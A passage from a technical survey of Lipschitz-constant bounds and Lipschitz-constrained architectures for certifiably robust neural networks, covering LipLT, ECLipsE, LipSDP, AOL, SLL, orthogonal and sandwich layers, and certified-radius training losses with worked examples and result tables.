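Fazlyab and colleagues also extend the refinement to whole networks, but their experiments use LipLT without it. Computing the row sums requires the entries of every block of matrices, which probably takes too much computation when training networks with large convolutions. The extended version also tracks the layer outputs instead of the pre-activations, so it loses some of the cancellation between layers.

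Syed and Hu do not compare their bounds with LipLT, but small ReLU networks from the earlier sections show that neither LipLT nor ECLipsE-Fast is always tighter:

| Network | Product bound | LipLT | ECLipsE-Fast | ECLipsE-GC, c = 1 | Refined loop bound and LipSDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(2, 1), diag(1, 2) | 4 | 3 | 3.02 | 2 | 2 |
| diag(2, 1), diag(1, 2), diag(2, 1) | 8 | 5 | 4.84 | 4 | 4 |
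| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Ten copies of the same in a chain | 1,024 | 1 | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The last column equals the true constant in every row. ECLipsE-Fast gives a slightly tighter bound than LipLT for the three diagonal matrices. In the chain, LipLT fully accounts for the cancellation between neighbouring weight matrices, but the ECLipsE-Fast bound still grows by a factor of √2 per block.

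Methods with diagonal multipliers have a strong advantage on the diagonal networks, because the units of those networks never mix. For a 100 × 100 matrix G with independent normal entries of variance 1/100, GᵀG has a largest eigenvalue of about 4 but absolute row sums of about 9. Using the row sums for T would make the nonlinear term of the loop bound about 1.5 times as large as using T = ‖G‖²I. The MNIST results also suggest that the advantage may not carry over to other networks, since ECLipsE-GC was worse than ECLipsE-Fast on three of the four networks.

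### Which of these bounds have served in training

Fazlyab and colleagues differentiate LipLT during training, as Tsuzuku and colleagues did with the product bound. Syed and Hu apply the ECLipsE formulas only to networks with fixed weights. We could also differentiate these formulas, since they consist of norms, row sums and matrix inverses, but how well training with them would work is an open question.

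Researchers have also used LipSDP in training, though mostly on small networks. The matrix inequality is not jointly convex in the weights and multipliers, so Pauli and colleagues set α = 0 and fix T, for example at the values that LipSDP finds for a network trained in the ordinary way. They can then rewrite the inequality to be linear in the weights and L².

They train with the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps two copies of the weights. Gradient steps reduce the training loss for one copy, a semidefinite program reduces the Lipschitz bound for the other, and a penalty pulls the two together. A variant keeps the second copy's Lipschitz constant below a chosen bound throughout training. The guarantee covers only the second copy, so that is the copy to deploy.

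ul Abdeen and colleagues apply the loop transformation to this problem. In the transformed variables, the inequality becomes convex in the weights and the multipliers at once, so T no longer has to stay fixed. The transformed weights are a nonlinear function of the actual ones, however, and the training problem as a whole remains non-convex. On MNIST they report these results:

| Training method | Accuracy, per cent | Certified Lipschitz bound |
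|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 96.5 | 140.6 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 90.4 | 15.3 |
| Pauli and colleagues | 96.3 | 13.2 |
| Loop-transformed version | 97.1 | 9.8 |

Both semidefinite methods reduce the bound by more than a factor of ten with little or no loss of accuracy. The table doesn't give certified accuracy, though, and a smaller Lipschitz constant may come with smaller logit margins.

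For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues propose RS-LMI, which replaces the large constraint with a small random projection for each layer. It needs only 5.4 gigabytes of memory for ResNet18, but it loses the tightness of LipSDP because its certificate is a version of the product bound, multiplying one norm estimate per layer. Each estimate is guaranteed only with high probability because the projections are random.

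### Local bounds

All the bounds so far assume that each unit's slope can take any value in its full interval. Within a small region around one input, the slopes of many units cover only part of that interval. If the pre-activation of a ReLU unit stays positive throughout the region, its slope is always 1, and if it stays negative, the slope is always 0. In either case the unit is linear in that region, so its interval shrinks to [1, 1] or [0, 0] and its quadratic constraint becomes the equation v = u or v = 0.

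In the diagonal example, both units are inactive within distance ½ of the input (−1, −1), so the local Lipschitz constant there is 0, although the global one is 2. A certificate from a local constant is valid only inside its region, so if the bound L holds within distance R of an image, the certified radius is the smaller of R and (logit margin)/(√2 · L).

Huang and others (2021) brought local bounds into training. When a ReLU unit stays inactive over the region, they remove its row from one weight matrix and its column from the next, which can only lower the norms. They also used a cut-off ReLU, which is flat above a threshold as well as below zero, so that more units become constant. The effect on certified accuracy was mixed. In Fazlyab and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, two versions of the local method reached 51.3 and 54.3 per cent, while GloRo, which uses a global product bound,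 reached 58.4 per cent. A version of the local method with MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, reached 60.7 per cent. On MNIST, the local method reached 55.8 per cent and GloRo 50.1.

Shi and others (2022) work mainly with the ℓ∞ norm. They propagate limits through the network to bound its slopes over a region, and can split the region into smaller parts when the bound is too loose.

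ECLipsE-Gen-Local combines local slope limits with the layer-by-layer form of LipSDP. It computes these limits using the diagonal of Γ_k, because pre-activation i can move by at most √Γ_k(i, i) times the input change. For a ball of radius R around an input, Xu and Sivaranjani evaluate the network at the centre and allow each pre-activation to move by up to R√Γ_k(i, i) in either direction. They use this range to compute each unit's new slope limits, then choose the layer's multipliers and continue to the next layer.

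Suppose a tanh unit has a pre-activation of 1.5 at the centre, √Γ_k(i, i) is 2, and the radius is 0.25. The pre-activation then stays between 1 and 2, so the slope stays between 0.07 and 0.42. The remainder ψ has a Lipschitz constant of 0.17 for this unit, compared with 0.5 globally. Xu and Sivaranjani's printed formula for the upper slope limit of tanh is correct here, but it fails when 0 lies strictly inside the range, because the limit must then be 1.

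Xu and Sivaranjani prove that narrower slope limits never make the optimal LipSDP bound worse. The most accurate version of their method solves a small semidefinite program at every layer with one multiplier per unit, and a faster version uses a single multiplier per layer. A third version has a closed form but replaces any positive lower slope limit with 0. It therefore allows a ReLU unit that is always active to have any slope from 0 to 1, and its bound is tightened only by units that are always inactive. The computation needed for all three grows linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani report speedups of several orders of magnitude over traditional semidefinite methods. They also find that for very small regions their bounds approach the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, and no valid local bound can be smaller than that norm.

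Training with local bounds would require a separate bound for each image in a batch, or 512 calculations per step with the CIFAR-10 batches that Fazlyab and colleagues use. They leave a local version of LipLT to future work and question whether local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other local verification methods, which can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

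## Building layers with a chosen Lipschitz limit

The methods so far calculate a bound from a network's weights. We can also design a layer whose Lipschitz constant stays below a chosen limit whatever values its weights take. Ordinary gradient training cannot break the limit, and certifying an image takes only a forward pass to find the logit margin. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) report that their largest such network took 8 seconds on four GPUs to certify the whole Tiny-ImageNet validation set. A method that computes local Lipschitz bounds took 41 minutes.

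### Solving the matrix inequality by hand

The matrix inequality from the previous section, which generalizes a theorem from *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), certifies a limit of √ρ for the residual layer h(x) = Hx + Gφ(Wx). Instead of searching for ρ with a solver, Fazlyab and colleagues fix it in advance and choose H and G so that the inequality becomes easy to satisfy. Its off-diagonal block is (α + β)WᵀT + HᵀG, which vanishes for

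H = √ρ · I and G = −((α + β)/√ρ)WᵀT.

HᵀH then cancels −ρI in the first diagonal block, and two conditions remain:

−2αβWᵀTW ⪯ 0,

((α + β)²/ρ)TWWᵀT − 2T ⪯ 0.

Multiplying the second condition by T⁻¹ from both sides gives

WWᵀ ⪯ (2ρ/(α + β)²)T⁻¹.

Every W and positive diagonal T that satisfy this give a layer

h(x) = √ρ · x − ((α + β)/√ρ)WᵀTφ(Wx)

with a Lipschitz constant of at most √ρ.

The first condition requires the activation to be monotone. WᵀTW is positive semidefinite, so −2αβWᵀTW cannot be positive if α ≥ 0, but for negative α it is positive unless W is zero. GELU is not monotone, with slopes from −0.129 to 1.129. With ρ = 1, W = 1 and T = 2, the layer is x − 2·GELU(x). Its slope ranges from −1.258 to 1.258, so it exceeds the intended Lipschitz limit of 1 by about a quarter.

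Gradient descent gives a more intuitive explanation. For a monotone φ, WᵀTφ(Wx) is the gradient of a convex function, and the layer is √ρ times one step of gradient descent on it. A short enough step on a convex function never moves two points further apart, and the condition on T keeps the step short enough. If φ decreases somewhere, the function is no longer convex, and a step can push nearby points apart.

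The formula is slightly stricter than necessary when α is positive. For leaky ReLU with slopes in [0.1, 1] and a single unit, the largest permitted T gives slopes of only ±0.82√ρ. The activation's slopes also lie in [0, 1], so we may set α = 0, which allows a nonlinear part 1.1 times as large.

### The layer and the loop bound

For a single ReLU unit with W = 1 and T = 2ρ, the condition holds with equality and the layer is

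√ρ · x − 2√ρ · ReLU(x) = −√ρ|x|.

Its Lipschitz constant is exactly √ρ. Setting √ρ = ½ gives the earlier example x/2 − ReLU(x). As in that example, the transformed bound is exact for every ρ, while the product-style bound is 3√ρ.

The transformed bound does not always equal √ρ. Suppose the input has two coordinates and the hidden unit depends only on the first, so that W = (1, 0). The layer computes −√ρ|x₁| and √ρ · x₂, and its constant is still √ρ. But H + ½GW is diag(0, √ρ), which has norm √ρ, and the nonlinear term adds another √ρ. The transformed bound and LipLT both give 2√ρ because they add the largest effects in two different directions. The layer's guarantee therefore depends on the matrix inequality, which the LipLT recursion could not replace.

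### Choosing T without a solver

It is easier to work with a diagonal matrix S that satisfies WWᵀ ⪯ S, and to set T = (2ρ/(α + β)²)S⁻¹. The layer becomes

h(x) = √ρ · [x − (2/(α + β))WᵀS⁻¹φ(Wx)].

A larger S is always safe, but it shrinks the nonlinear part. Three formulas give a valid S directly:

- **Spectral norm.** S = ‖W‖²I. With ReLU and ρ = 1 this is the convex potential layer that Meunier and others derived in 2022 from the gradient-descent view.
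- **Row sums.** Sᵢᵢ is the sum of the absolute values in row i of WWᵀ. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, introduced this kind of rescaling, known as AOL, for linear layers, both fully connected and convolutional. The rescaled matrix S^(−½)W has norm at most 1.
- **Scaled row sums.** Sᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ · qⱼ/qᵢ, with positive numbers qᵢ that training adjusts along with W. Araujo and colleagues call residual layers with this choice SDP-based Lipschitz layers, or SLL.

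The row sums are valid by the Gershgorin circle theorem, because they make each diagonal entry of S − WWᵀ at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. The factors qⱼ/qᵢ correspond to rescaling the hidden layer's coordinates, which doesn't change the matrix's eigenvalues.

As an example, take W with rows (2, 0) and (½, √¾), so that WWᵀ has diagonal entries 4 and 1 and off-diagonal entries 1:

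| Choice | S for unit 1 | S for unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| AOL row sums | 5 | 2 |
| SLL with q₂/q₁ = 2 | 6 | 1.5 |
| SLL with q₂/q₁ = 0.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

On its own, unit 2 would need only S = 1. Because unit 1 has large weights, the spectral norm reduces unit 2's contribution to less than a quarter of what it could be. The row sums reduce it to a half, and training can adjust q to allow one unit a larger contribution. With two units, the scaled sums include every S that we cannot improve for one unit without making it worse for the other. With more units, the sums can be larger than necessary, because taking absolute values ignores cancellations between positive and negative entries.

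Row sums are also safer than power iteration because they are exact apart from rounding. If power iteration underestimates ‖W‖, the spectral choice of S is too small and the layer can exceed its limit.

AOL is named for its weights after training, which Prach and Lampert found to be close to orthogonal. Araujo and colleagues give the reason that, among all S for which S − WWᵀ is diagonally dominant, the plain row sums bring the rescaled matrix closest to an orthogonal one. An S outside this group may do better, but finding it means solving a convex program for every layer. Before training, the matrices can be far from orthogonal. For the random 100 × 100 matrix of the previous section, the row sums are about 9 and the squared norm about 4, so the rescaled matrix has a norm of about ⅔. The norms of ten such layers multiply to 0.017.

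### What a free ρ changes

The layers of Araujo and colleagues are the case ρ = 1. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced ρ because the true constant of a 1-Lipschitz layer can be less than 1, so that a stack of them may shrink differences between inputs too much. A single layer can already do this completely. With W = (1, −1)ᵀ and row sums S = 2I, the SLL layer is

x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which is zero for every x. In a milder case, 20 layers with a true constant of 0.9 each have a combined constant of at most 0.12.

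Setting √ρ = 1/0.9 in each of the 20 layers restores the scale but raises the certified limit of the stack from 1 to 8.2. If all the logit margins also grow by a factor of 8.2, the certified radii do not change.

For a stack made only of these layers, with α = 0, LipLT cannot improve on the product of the limits √ρ. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that this product can be a crude bound, and they present the loop transformation as the way to improve it. But LipLT uses only the weights and the slope interval [0, β], which includes 0, so its bound must also hold for an activation that is zero everywhere. With that activation, the stack multiplies its input by the product of the √ρ, so no valid bound of this kind can be smaller. The same is true of LipSDP. LipLT can still help if there are other linear layers between the residual ones, or if α is positive.

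With ReLU, a free ρ adds even less. Because ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z) for positive s, we can move all the factors √ρ to the network's output by adjusting the biases, which leaves an ordinary SLL network multiplied by one number. That number affects training, because cross-entropy depends on the absolute size of the margins, but it does not change which decision boundaries the network can represent. With tanh, the scale also determines how much of the curve the inputs cover.

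Scaling also cannot produce every residual layer with a limit above 1. The linear path of a scaled layer is always √ρ · x. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, give an example of a layer with the linear path x and a limit of 1.001. The matrix inequality certifies this layer, but no scaled SLL layer with the same hidden units reproduces it.

The residual form requires the input and output to have the same dimension, so the network needs other layers wherever the number of features changes. The layer's Jacobian is also always symmetric, so no single layer can rotate its input by 90 degrees.

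Fazlyab and colleagues proved the limit for general ρ but trained only plain convolutional networks, without these layers. With ReLU, these layers are equivalent to SLL layers, so later experiments with SLL networks at limits above 1 effectively test the same design. Two of those experiments appear below.

### Orthogonal layers

The simplest way to keep a network 1-Lipschitz is to give every linear layer a norm of at most 1 and use a 1-Lipschitz activation. Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm achieves this, but it leaves the smaller singular values below 1, so gradients shrink as they pass back through the layers. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector because all its singular values equal 1.

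Training needs a formula that turns freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. Luo and colleagues describe three:

- The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix V − Vᵀ is orthogonal. For real matrices its determinant is always 1, so it can produce rotations but not a single reflection.
- The Cayley transform (I + ½B)(I − ½B)⁻¹ of a skew-symmetric B is orthogonal too. In two dimensions, with off-diagonal entries ±t, it rotates by 2 arctan(t/2), which is 90 degrees for t = 2. It approaches 180 degrees only as t grows without limit, because it can't produce a matrix with the eigenvalue −1.
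- Björck's iteration moves a given matrix step by step towards the nearest orthogonal one. In its simplest version, each step replaces every singular value σ by σ(3 − σ²)/2, which takes 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. If the starting norm is at most 2, no later value exceeds 1, so stopping early is safe. A singular value of zero stays zero, however.

These formulas take a lot of computation for convolutions. The exponential requires 6 to 12 convolutions per layer, in both training and inference, and the Cayley transform requires matrix inverses. In the comparison by Araujo and colleagues, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds for an SLL network with 41 million parameters, 30 seconds for a Cayley network with 21 million, and 52 seconds for an exponential network with 27 million.

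Orthogonal layers with ReLU also exclude some functions that meet the Lipschitz limit of 1, such as |x|. A ReLU network with one hidden layer has input weights wᵢ and output weights gᵢ. To compute |x|, the products gᵢwᵢ must add up to 1 over the units with positive wᵢ, which determine the slope far to the right, and to −1 over the units with negative wᵢ, which determine the slope far to the left. The absolute values of all the products then add up to at least 2, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the product of the two weight norms is also at least 2. If each norm is at most 1, the largest multiple of |x| the network can compute is |x|/2. The same restriction applies to AOL and spectral normalization. A single SLL unit, however, can compute −|x|.

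### Sorting activations

In 2019, Anil, Lucas and Grosse proposed changing the activation instead. GroupSort divides the hidden values into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin is GroupSort with groups of two, so it outputs the larger value of each pair and then the smaller. Sorting rearranges the values, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and gradients keep their norm. A network with MaxMin can compute |x| without any weight matrix of norm above 1. The input weights (1, −1)/√2 turn x into x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin puts the larger first, and the output weights (1, −1)/√2 give |x|.

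The drawback is that individual units no longer have slope limits. If the input of MaxMin changes from (0, 1) to (2, 1), the output changes from (1, 0) to (2, 1). The second output changes by 1 although the second input stays the same, which cannot happen with a slope-restricted activation. For this unit, the input change is u = 0 and the output change is v = 1, so v(u − v) = −1, which violates the LipSDP inequality v(u − v) ≥ 0.

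MaxMin therefore can't replace ReLU in an SLL layer, as Araujo and colleagues note. With two units and W = S = I, the layer would be x − 2·MaxMin(x). Where MaxMin swaps the coordinates, this map stretches the direction (1, −1) by a factor of 3. The loop transformation doesn't help, because subtracting cz from MaxMin leaves a remainder with Lipschitz constant 1 + |c|, which is smallest when c = 0. Linear AOL layers and orthogonal layers work with any 1-Lipschitz activation, including MaxMin.

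*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) adapts the semidefinite program to such activations by replacing the inequality for each unit with one for each group. It uses two properties of sorting: the output of a group never changes by more than its input, and sorting preserves the sum of the group. The second property can tighten the bound considerably. For example, with input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), the network computes max(x, −x) + min(x, −x), which is always zero. The product bound is 2, but the preserved sum shows that the output is constant. The paper also derives constraints for Householder activations, which reflect a group of values when it lies on one side of a plane. These semidefinite programs certify networks after training and remain hard to apply to large ones.

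### The sandwich layer

All the designs above limit each layer separately. Wang and Manchester instead limit the network as a whole. Their network consists of sandwich layers,

h(x) = √2 · AᵀΨφ(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix, φ has slopes in [0, 1], and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. A Cayley transform produces A and B from unconstrained parameters.

We can check the limit of 1 directly. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. Diagonal matrices commute, so Ψ cancels from the Jacobian, which is 2AᵀDB. For any unit vectors a and b, write p = Aa and q = Bb. Then

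aᵀ(2AᵀDB)b = Σ 2dᵢpᵢqᵢ ≤ ½ Σ (pᵢ + qᵢ)² = ½‖Aa + Bb‖² ≤ 1.

If pᵢqᵢ is positive, the first inequality follows from dᵢ ≤ 1 and 4pᵢqᵢ ≤ (pᵢ + qᵢ)². If pᵢqᵢ is negative, it follows from dᵢ ≥ 0, which requires a monotone activation. The last step holds because the combined matrix (A B) has norm 1 and the combined vector of a and b has squared length 2.

With A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and Ψ = I, the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, so it doesn't lose the factor of 2 that orthogonal ReLU layers lose.

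Multiplying the output matrix of one sandwich layer by the input matrix of the next gives the weight matrices of an ordinary feedforward network. Wang and Manchester prove that this construction, with scaling at the input and output for limits other than 1, yields exactly the networks that LipSDP certifies at the chosen limit. So no other design that relies on LipSDP can allow more feedforward networks. The construction does exclude networks that meet the limit but have a LipSDP bound above it. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the construction excludes it at a limit of 1 because its LipSDP bound is 2.

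To test how much of the limit each design actually uses, Wang and Manchester fitted networks to a square wave, whose jumps reward the steepest slope available. They then searched for the largest slope and divided it by the imposed limit. The results are in per cent:

| Imposed limit | Sandwich | SLL | Orthogonal | AOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 74.1 | 77.2 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 90.5 | 72.8 | 45.2 |
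| 10 | 94.0 | 67.9 | 64.5 | 47.9 |

At a limit of 1, each layer of the AOL and orthogonal networks came within 1 per cent of its own limit, so nearly all the shortfall arose from combining the layers. In the sandwich network, the product of the weight matrices' norms was 65.9, although the certified limit was 1. In the SLL results at limits 5 and 10, the scaled layer restored the output's scale, but the network used less and less of its certified limit. The problem is only one-dimensional, and the slopes found by search may be too low, but the differences are large.

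The sandwich design gives up skip connections, as Fazlyab and colleagues point out. It also needs matrix inverses. For a convolution on a 32 × 32 image, the Cayley transform has to invert 544 complex matrices, one for each frequency that symmetry doesn't determine. The convolution also has to wrap around at the image's edges. At 48 million parameters, an epoch on CIFAR-100 took 78 seconds with sandwich layers and 55 with orthogonal ones. Users also have to choose the Lipschitz limit. For their tests on larger datasets, Wang and Manchester trained networks with limits from 0.5 to 16 and kept the most robust.

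### Designs from 2025 and 2026

More recently, ul Abdeen and colleagues have used ordinary layers instead of layers with a built-in limit. They impose the semidefinite constraint during training, as the previous section describes. Their version also uses the lower slope α and allows activations that are not monotone.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, abandon monotone activations altogether. Their quadrature layer is

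y ↦ AΛcos(Λ⁻¹y) + BΛsin(Λ⁻¹y),

with a positive diagonal matrix Λ that sets the wavelengths. The squares of the sine and cosine add up to 1, so the map from y to the two groups of waves preserves the length of every small change, for any Λ. The only possible stretching comes from the combined matrix (A B), and the product bound multiplies the norms of these matrices. The slopes of each wave fill the interval [−1, 1], so the loop transformation would gain nothing here. The limit isn't built in either. Training adds the product bound to the loss with a weight μ, which it multiplies from time to time by the ratio of the current bound to the desired one. The network crosses the limit repeatedly during training, and only versions below it count.

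On MNIST, Kuang and colleagues compared this method with sandwich, AOL, SLL and convex potential layers at ten limits from 10 to 100. The quadrature network had the lowest training loss at the seven largest limits, and the convex potential layers had the lowest at the three smallest. SLL did worse than the convex potential layers at every limit, although it includes them as a special case, so the extra freedom in q did not help here. At a limit of 10, a plain ReLU network with the same penalty on its product bound had 7.5 times the loss of the sandwich network, but at the three largest limits its loss was slightly lower than the sandwich network's. So monotonicity helped most when the limit was strict. The practical differences are small, since test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent for every method and limit.

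The result was clearer in a second test, where Kuang and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it, and compared them with principal component analysis, the best linear method. SLL, convex potential and MaxMin networks had practically the same training error as the linear method, and sandwich networks had a higher error at all five sizes. The quadrature networks' error was 12 to 24 per cent lower than the linear method's. These networks use only the product bound, in an architecture that avoids some of the causes of its looseness.

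## Using the bound in a training loss

An ordinary network has no built-in Lipschitz limit, so the training loss has to reward robustness. Fazlyab and colleagues developed LipLT for one such loss, certified radius maximization (CRM). CRM rewards a large lower bound on the distance from each training image to the decision boundary, where the correct class and the highest-scoring other class have equal scores.

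### Two kinds of margin

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, depends on differences between scores. For an image with correct class y it equals

log(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^{−(z_y − z_i)}),

which approaches zero as the correct score pulls ahead of all the others. The formula contains no distances between inputs.

Suppose the input is a single number and the training data are two points from different classes, one at −1 and one at 1. The score difference between the classes is 10·tanh(100(x − 0.95)) in network A and 2x in network B. Both networks classify the two points correctly. A has a logit margin of about 10 at each point and a cross-entropy of about 0.00005, while B has a margin of 2 and a cross-entropy of 0.13. But A's decision boundary is at 0.95, only 0.05 from the point at 1, while B's is at 0, a distance of 1 from both points. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore favours A, even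 though it is far less robust. Dividing each margin by the steepest slope of the score difference, 1,000 for A and 2 for B, gives certified radii of 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which ranks B higher.

### A lower bound on the distance

Calculating the exact distance to the boundary takes too long during training. For ReLU networks and the ℓ∞ norm, for example, it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program for every image. Yuancheng Xu and others (2023) instead approximate the distance by repeatedly linearizing the network, but their result is not a proven lower bound.

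CRM uses the pairwise Lipschitz constant L_yi, which is the Lipschitz constant of the difference z_y − z_i. A perturbation δ can lower this difference by at most L_yi · ‖δ‖, so class i cannot overtake class y as long as ‖δ‖ is less than (z_y − z_i)/L_yi. This has to hold for every rival, which gives the certified radius

R = min_{i≠y} (z_y − z_i)/L_yi.

Suppose the scores are 3, 1 and 0.5, the first class is correct, and its pairwise constants with the other two are 4 and 10. The ratios are 2/4 = 0.5 and 2.5/10 = 0.25, so the certified radius is 0.25. The class with the lowest score determines the radius because its difference from the correct score can shrink fastest. The formula with a single constant, (logit margin)/(√2 · L), gives a radius of at most 0.2, because √2 · L cannot be smaller than the largest pairwise constant.

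The minimum has kinks where two ratios are equal, and elsewhere its gradient involves only one rival. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore replace it with a smooth version. With rᵢ for the ratio of class i and a positive number t, this is

R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ_{i≠y} e^{−t·rᵢ}.

The sum has K − 1 positive terms, the largest of which is e^{−tR}. It therefore lies between e^{−tR} and (K − 1)e^{−tR}, and taking logarithms gives

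R − log(K − 1)/t ≤ R_soft ≤ R.

In the example with t = 5, the sum is 0.082 + 0.287 = 0.369 and R_soft is about 0.20, which is 0.05 below the exact minimum. The error is at most log(2)/5, or about 0.14.

The error can exceed the radius itself, making R_soft negative for an image with a positive certified radius. With ten classes and t = 5, the setting for CIFAR-10, the limit on the error is 0.44, about three times the perturbation size of 36/255, or 0.141. A negative value does no harm in training, since adding a constant to the loss leaves its gradient unchanged, and Fazlyab and colleagues use the exact minimum to certify the finished network.

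The parameter t also determines how the gradient is divided between the rivals. Each ratio rᵢ gets a weight proportional to e^{−t·rᵢ}. In the example, the closer rival gets 78 per cent of the weight at t = 5 and 95 per cent at t = 12.

### The full loss

The CRM loss for one image is

cross-entropy − λ · R_soft, if the prediction is correct and R ≤ r₀,

and just the cross-entropy otherwise. The number λ sets the value of distance relative to accuracy. The cut-off r₀ ends the reward once an image is far enough from the boundary, and the test for this uses the exact R even though the reward uses R_soft. At the cut-off the loss jumps, but gradient descent responds only to slopes, so the image simply stops receiving the reward.

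Fazlyab and colleagues chose these values by hand:

| Dataset | Perturbation size | r₀ | t | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 2.2 | 5 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 0.2 | 5 | 15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.141 | 0.2 | 12 | 150 |

The cut-off is about 1.4 times the perturbation size in each case. For Tiny-ImageNet, t = 12 makes up for the larger number of classes, because log(199)/12 is again 0.44.

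The reward is linear in R_soft. Yuancheng Xu and others recommended a strictly convex penalty, which pushes harder on the images closest to the boundary. They were concerned that moving the boundary away from some images brings it closer to others. Fazlyab and colleagues found that a strictly convex penalty gave no significant improvement.

A loss that rewards the logit margin and separately penalizes the Lipschitz constant L of the whole network would be simpler, but its value would depend on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the certified radius. For a network with margin 2 and L = 2, multiplying the last layer by 5 lowers the loss −margin + 0.5 · L from −1 to −5. This rescaling does not change the ratios in CRM. The cross-entropy term still falls when the scores grow, but that no longer reduces the reward for distance.

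### Computing the pairwise constants

The difference between two scores is itself the output of a network, with the same layers except the last. If wᵢ is row i of the last weight matrix W_L, the last layer of this network is the single row d = wᵢ − wⱼ. LipLT then gives

L_ij = c^L ‖d W_{L−1} ⋯ W₀‖ + r · Σ_{k=1}^{L} c^{L−k} ‖d W_{L−1} ⋯ W_k‖ · m_{k−1},

where the norm in the term for k = L is just ‖d‖. The values m₀ to m_{L−1} are the same for every pair, so we compute them only once. Each remaining product is a single row, and its spectral norm is its length. Passing d backward through the layers once gives all these lengths, with no power iteration.

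There are three cheaper substitutes:

- √2 · L, which needs only the constant L of the whole network,
- Lᵢ + Lⱼ, the sum of the constants of the two individual scores,
- m_{L−1} · ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ for activations with β = 1, which applies LipLT up to the last hidden layer and the product rule to the last weight matrix.

In the earlier three-matrix example, with weight matrices diag(2, 1), diag(1, 2) and diag(2, 1), the true Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two outputs is 4.47. LipLT gives a bound of 5.89 for the pair. The product rule for the last layer gives 3 · √5 = 6.71, √2 · L gives 7.07, and Lᵢ + Lⱼ gives 5 + 3 = 8.

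For networks trained with CRM, Fazlyab and colleagues report these averages over all pairs, computed with LipLT:

| Dataset | L_ij | Lᵢ + Lⱼ | √2 · L |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

On MNIST, √2 · L is 6.5 times the average pairwise constant. Much of this gap may come from a shared term, meaning a function of the input that is added to every score. Such a term changes neither the predictions nor the CRM loss, but it can raise L and each Lᵢ. Training with pairwise constants does not penalize this shared term, so the gap may be smaller in networks trained with one of the substitutes.

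Pairwise constants predate CRM. Tsuzuku and colleagues used the norm of wᵢ − wⱼ for the last layer, with a product bound for the rest. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021), which introduced GloRo, mainly used Lᵢ + Lⱼ but also defined a "margin Lipschitz constant" for each pair of classes. Fazlyab and colleagues add a pairwise bound that accounts for cancellation between layers, and a loss that uses it.

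### The cost of many classes

With K classes there are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the CIFAR-10 network, each pair needs one backward pass through eight weight matrices, so all pairs together need 360 single-layer passes. Fazlyab and colleagues count 36 passes per pair, but their algorithm needs only 8 because it records a norm after every layer. Computing the values m₀ to m₆, which all pairs share, takes another 924 passes with five rounds of power iteration. All 45 pairwise constants therefore take 1,284 passes, slightly fewer than the 1,320 for the constant of the whole network, because the last layer no longer needs power iteration.

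Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, which form 19,900 pairs. The network used for it has ten weight matrices, so the pairs would need 199,000 passes, compared with about 1,800 for the shared values. Processing the pairs together would mean sending 19,900 vectors backward at every training step, while a batch contains only 256 images. Fazlyab and colleagues therefore used the product rule for the last layer on this dataset.

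They also suggest drawing each batch from a small number of classes and computing only the constants for pairs of classes within the batch. A batch with 20 classes would then need 190 constants. However, the certified radius is a minimum over all rival classes, and leaving out those with no image in the batch could make it too large. Keeping every rival for the 20 classes takes 3,790 constants, a fifth of the full number.

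### How training behaves

Training with CRM starts with a warm-up on cross-entropy alone. The warm-up lasts one epoch on MNIST, where accuracy passes 90 per cent in that time, and ten epochs on the other datasets. Without it, the networks reached much lower accuracy or did not learn at all. This may be because the reward applies only to correct predictions. An untrained network that assigns every image to the same class is correct on about a tenth of the images in a ten-class dataset, and training with the reward then pushes that class's lead even higher.

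A long warm-up can also cause training to fail. In some runs the CRM term was large compared with the cross-entropy, but certified accuracy did not rise. The formula suggests that this happens when the Lipschitz constants have grown very large, because the CRM term does less to reduce them as they grow. All the ratios are then close to zero and R_soft is about −log(K − 1)/t. On CIFAR-10 the CRM term then adds about 15 × 0.44 = 6.6 to the loss, but its gradient is small. Raising a score difference by a small amount increases the reward by at most λ/L_yi times that amount. This factor is about 1.4 for a constant of 11 and 0.015 for a constant of 1,000.

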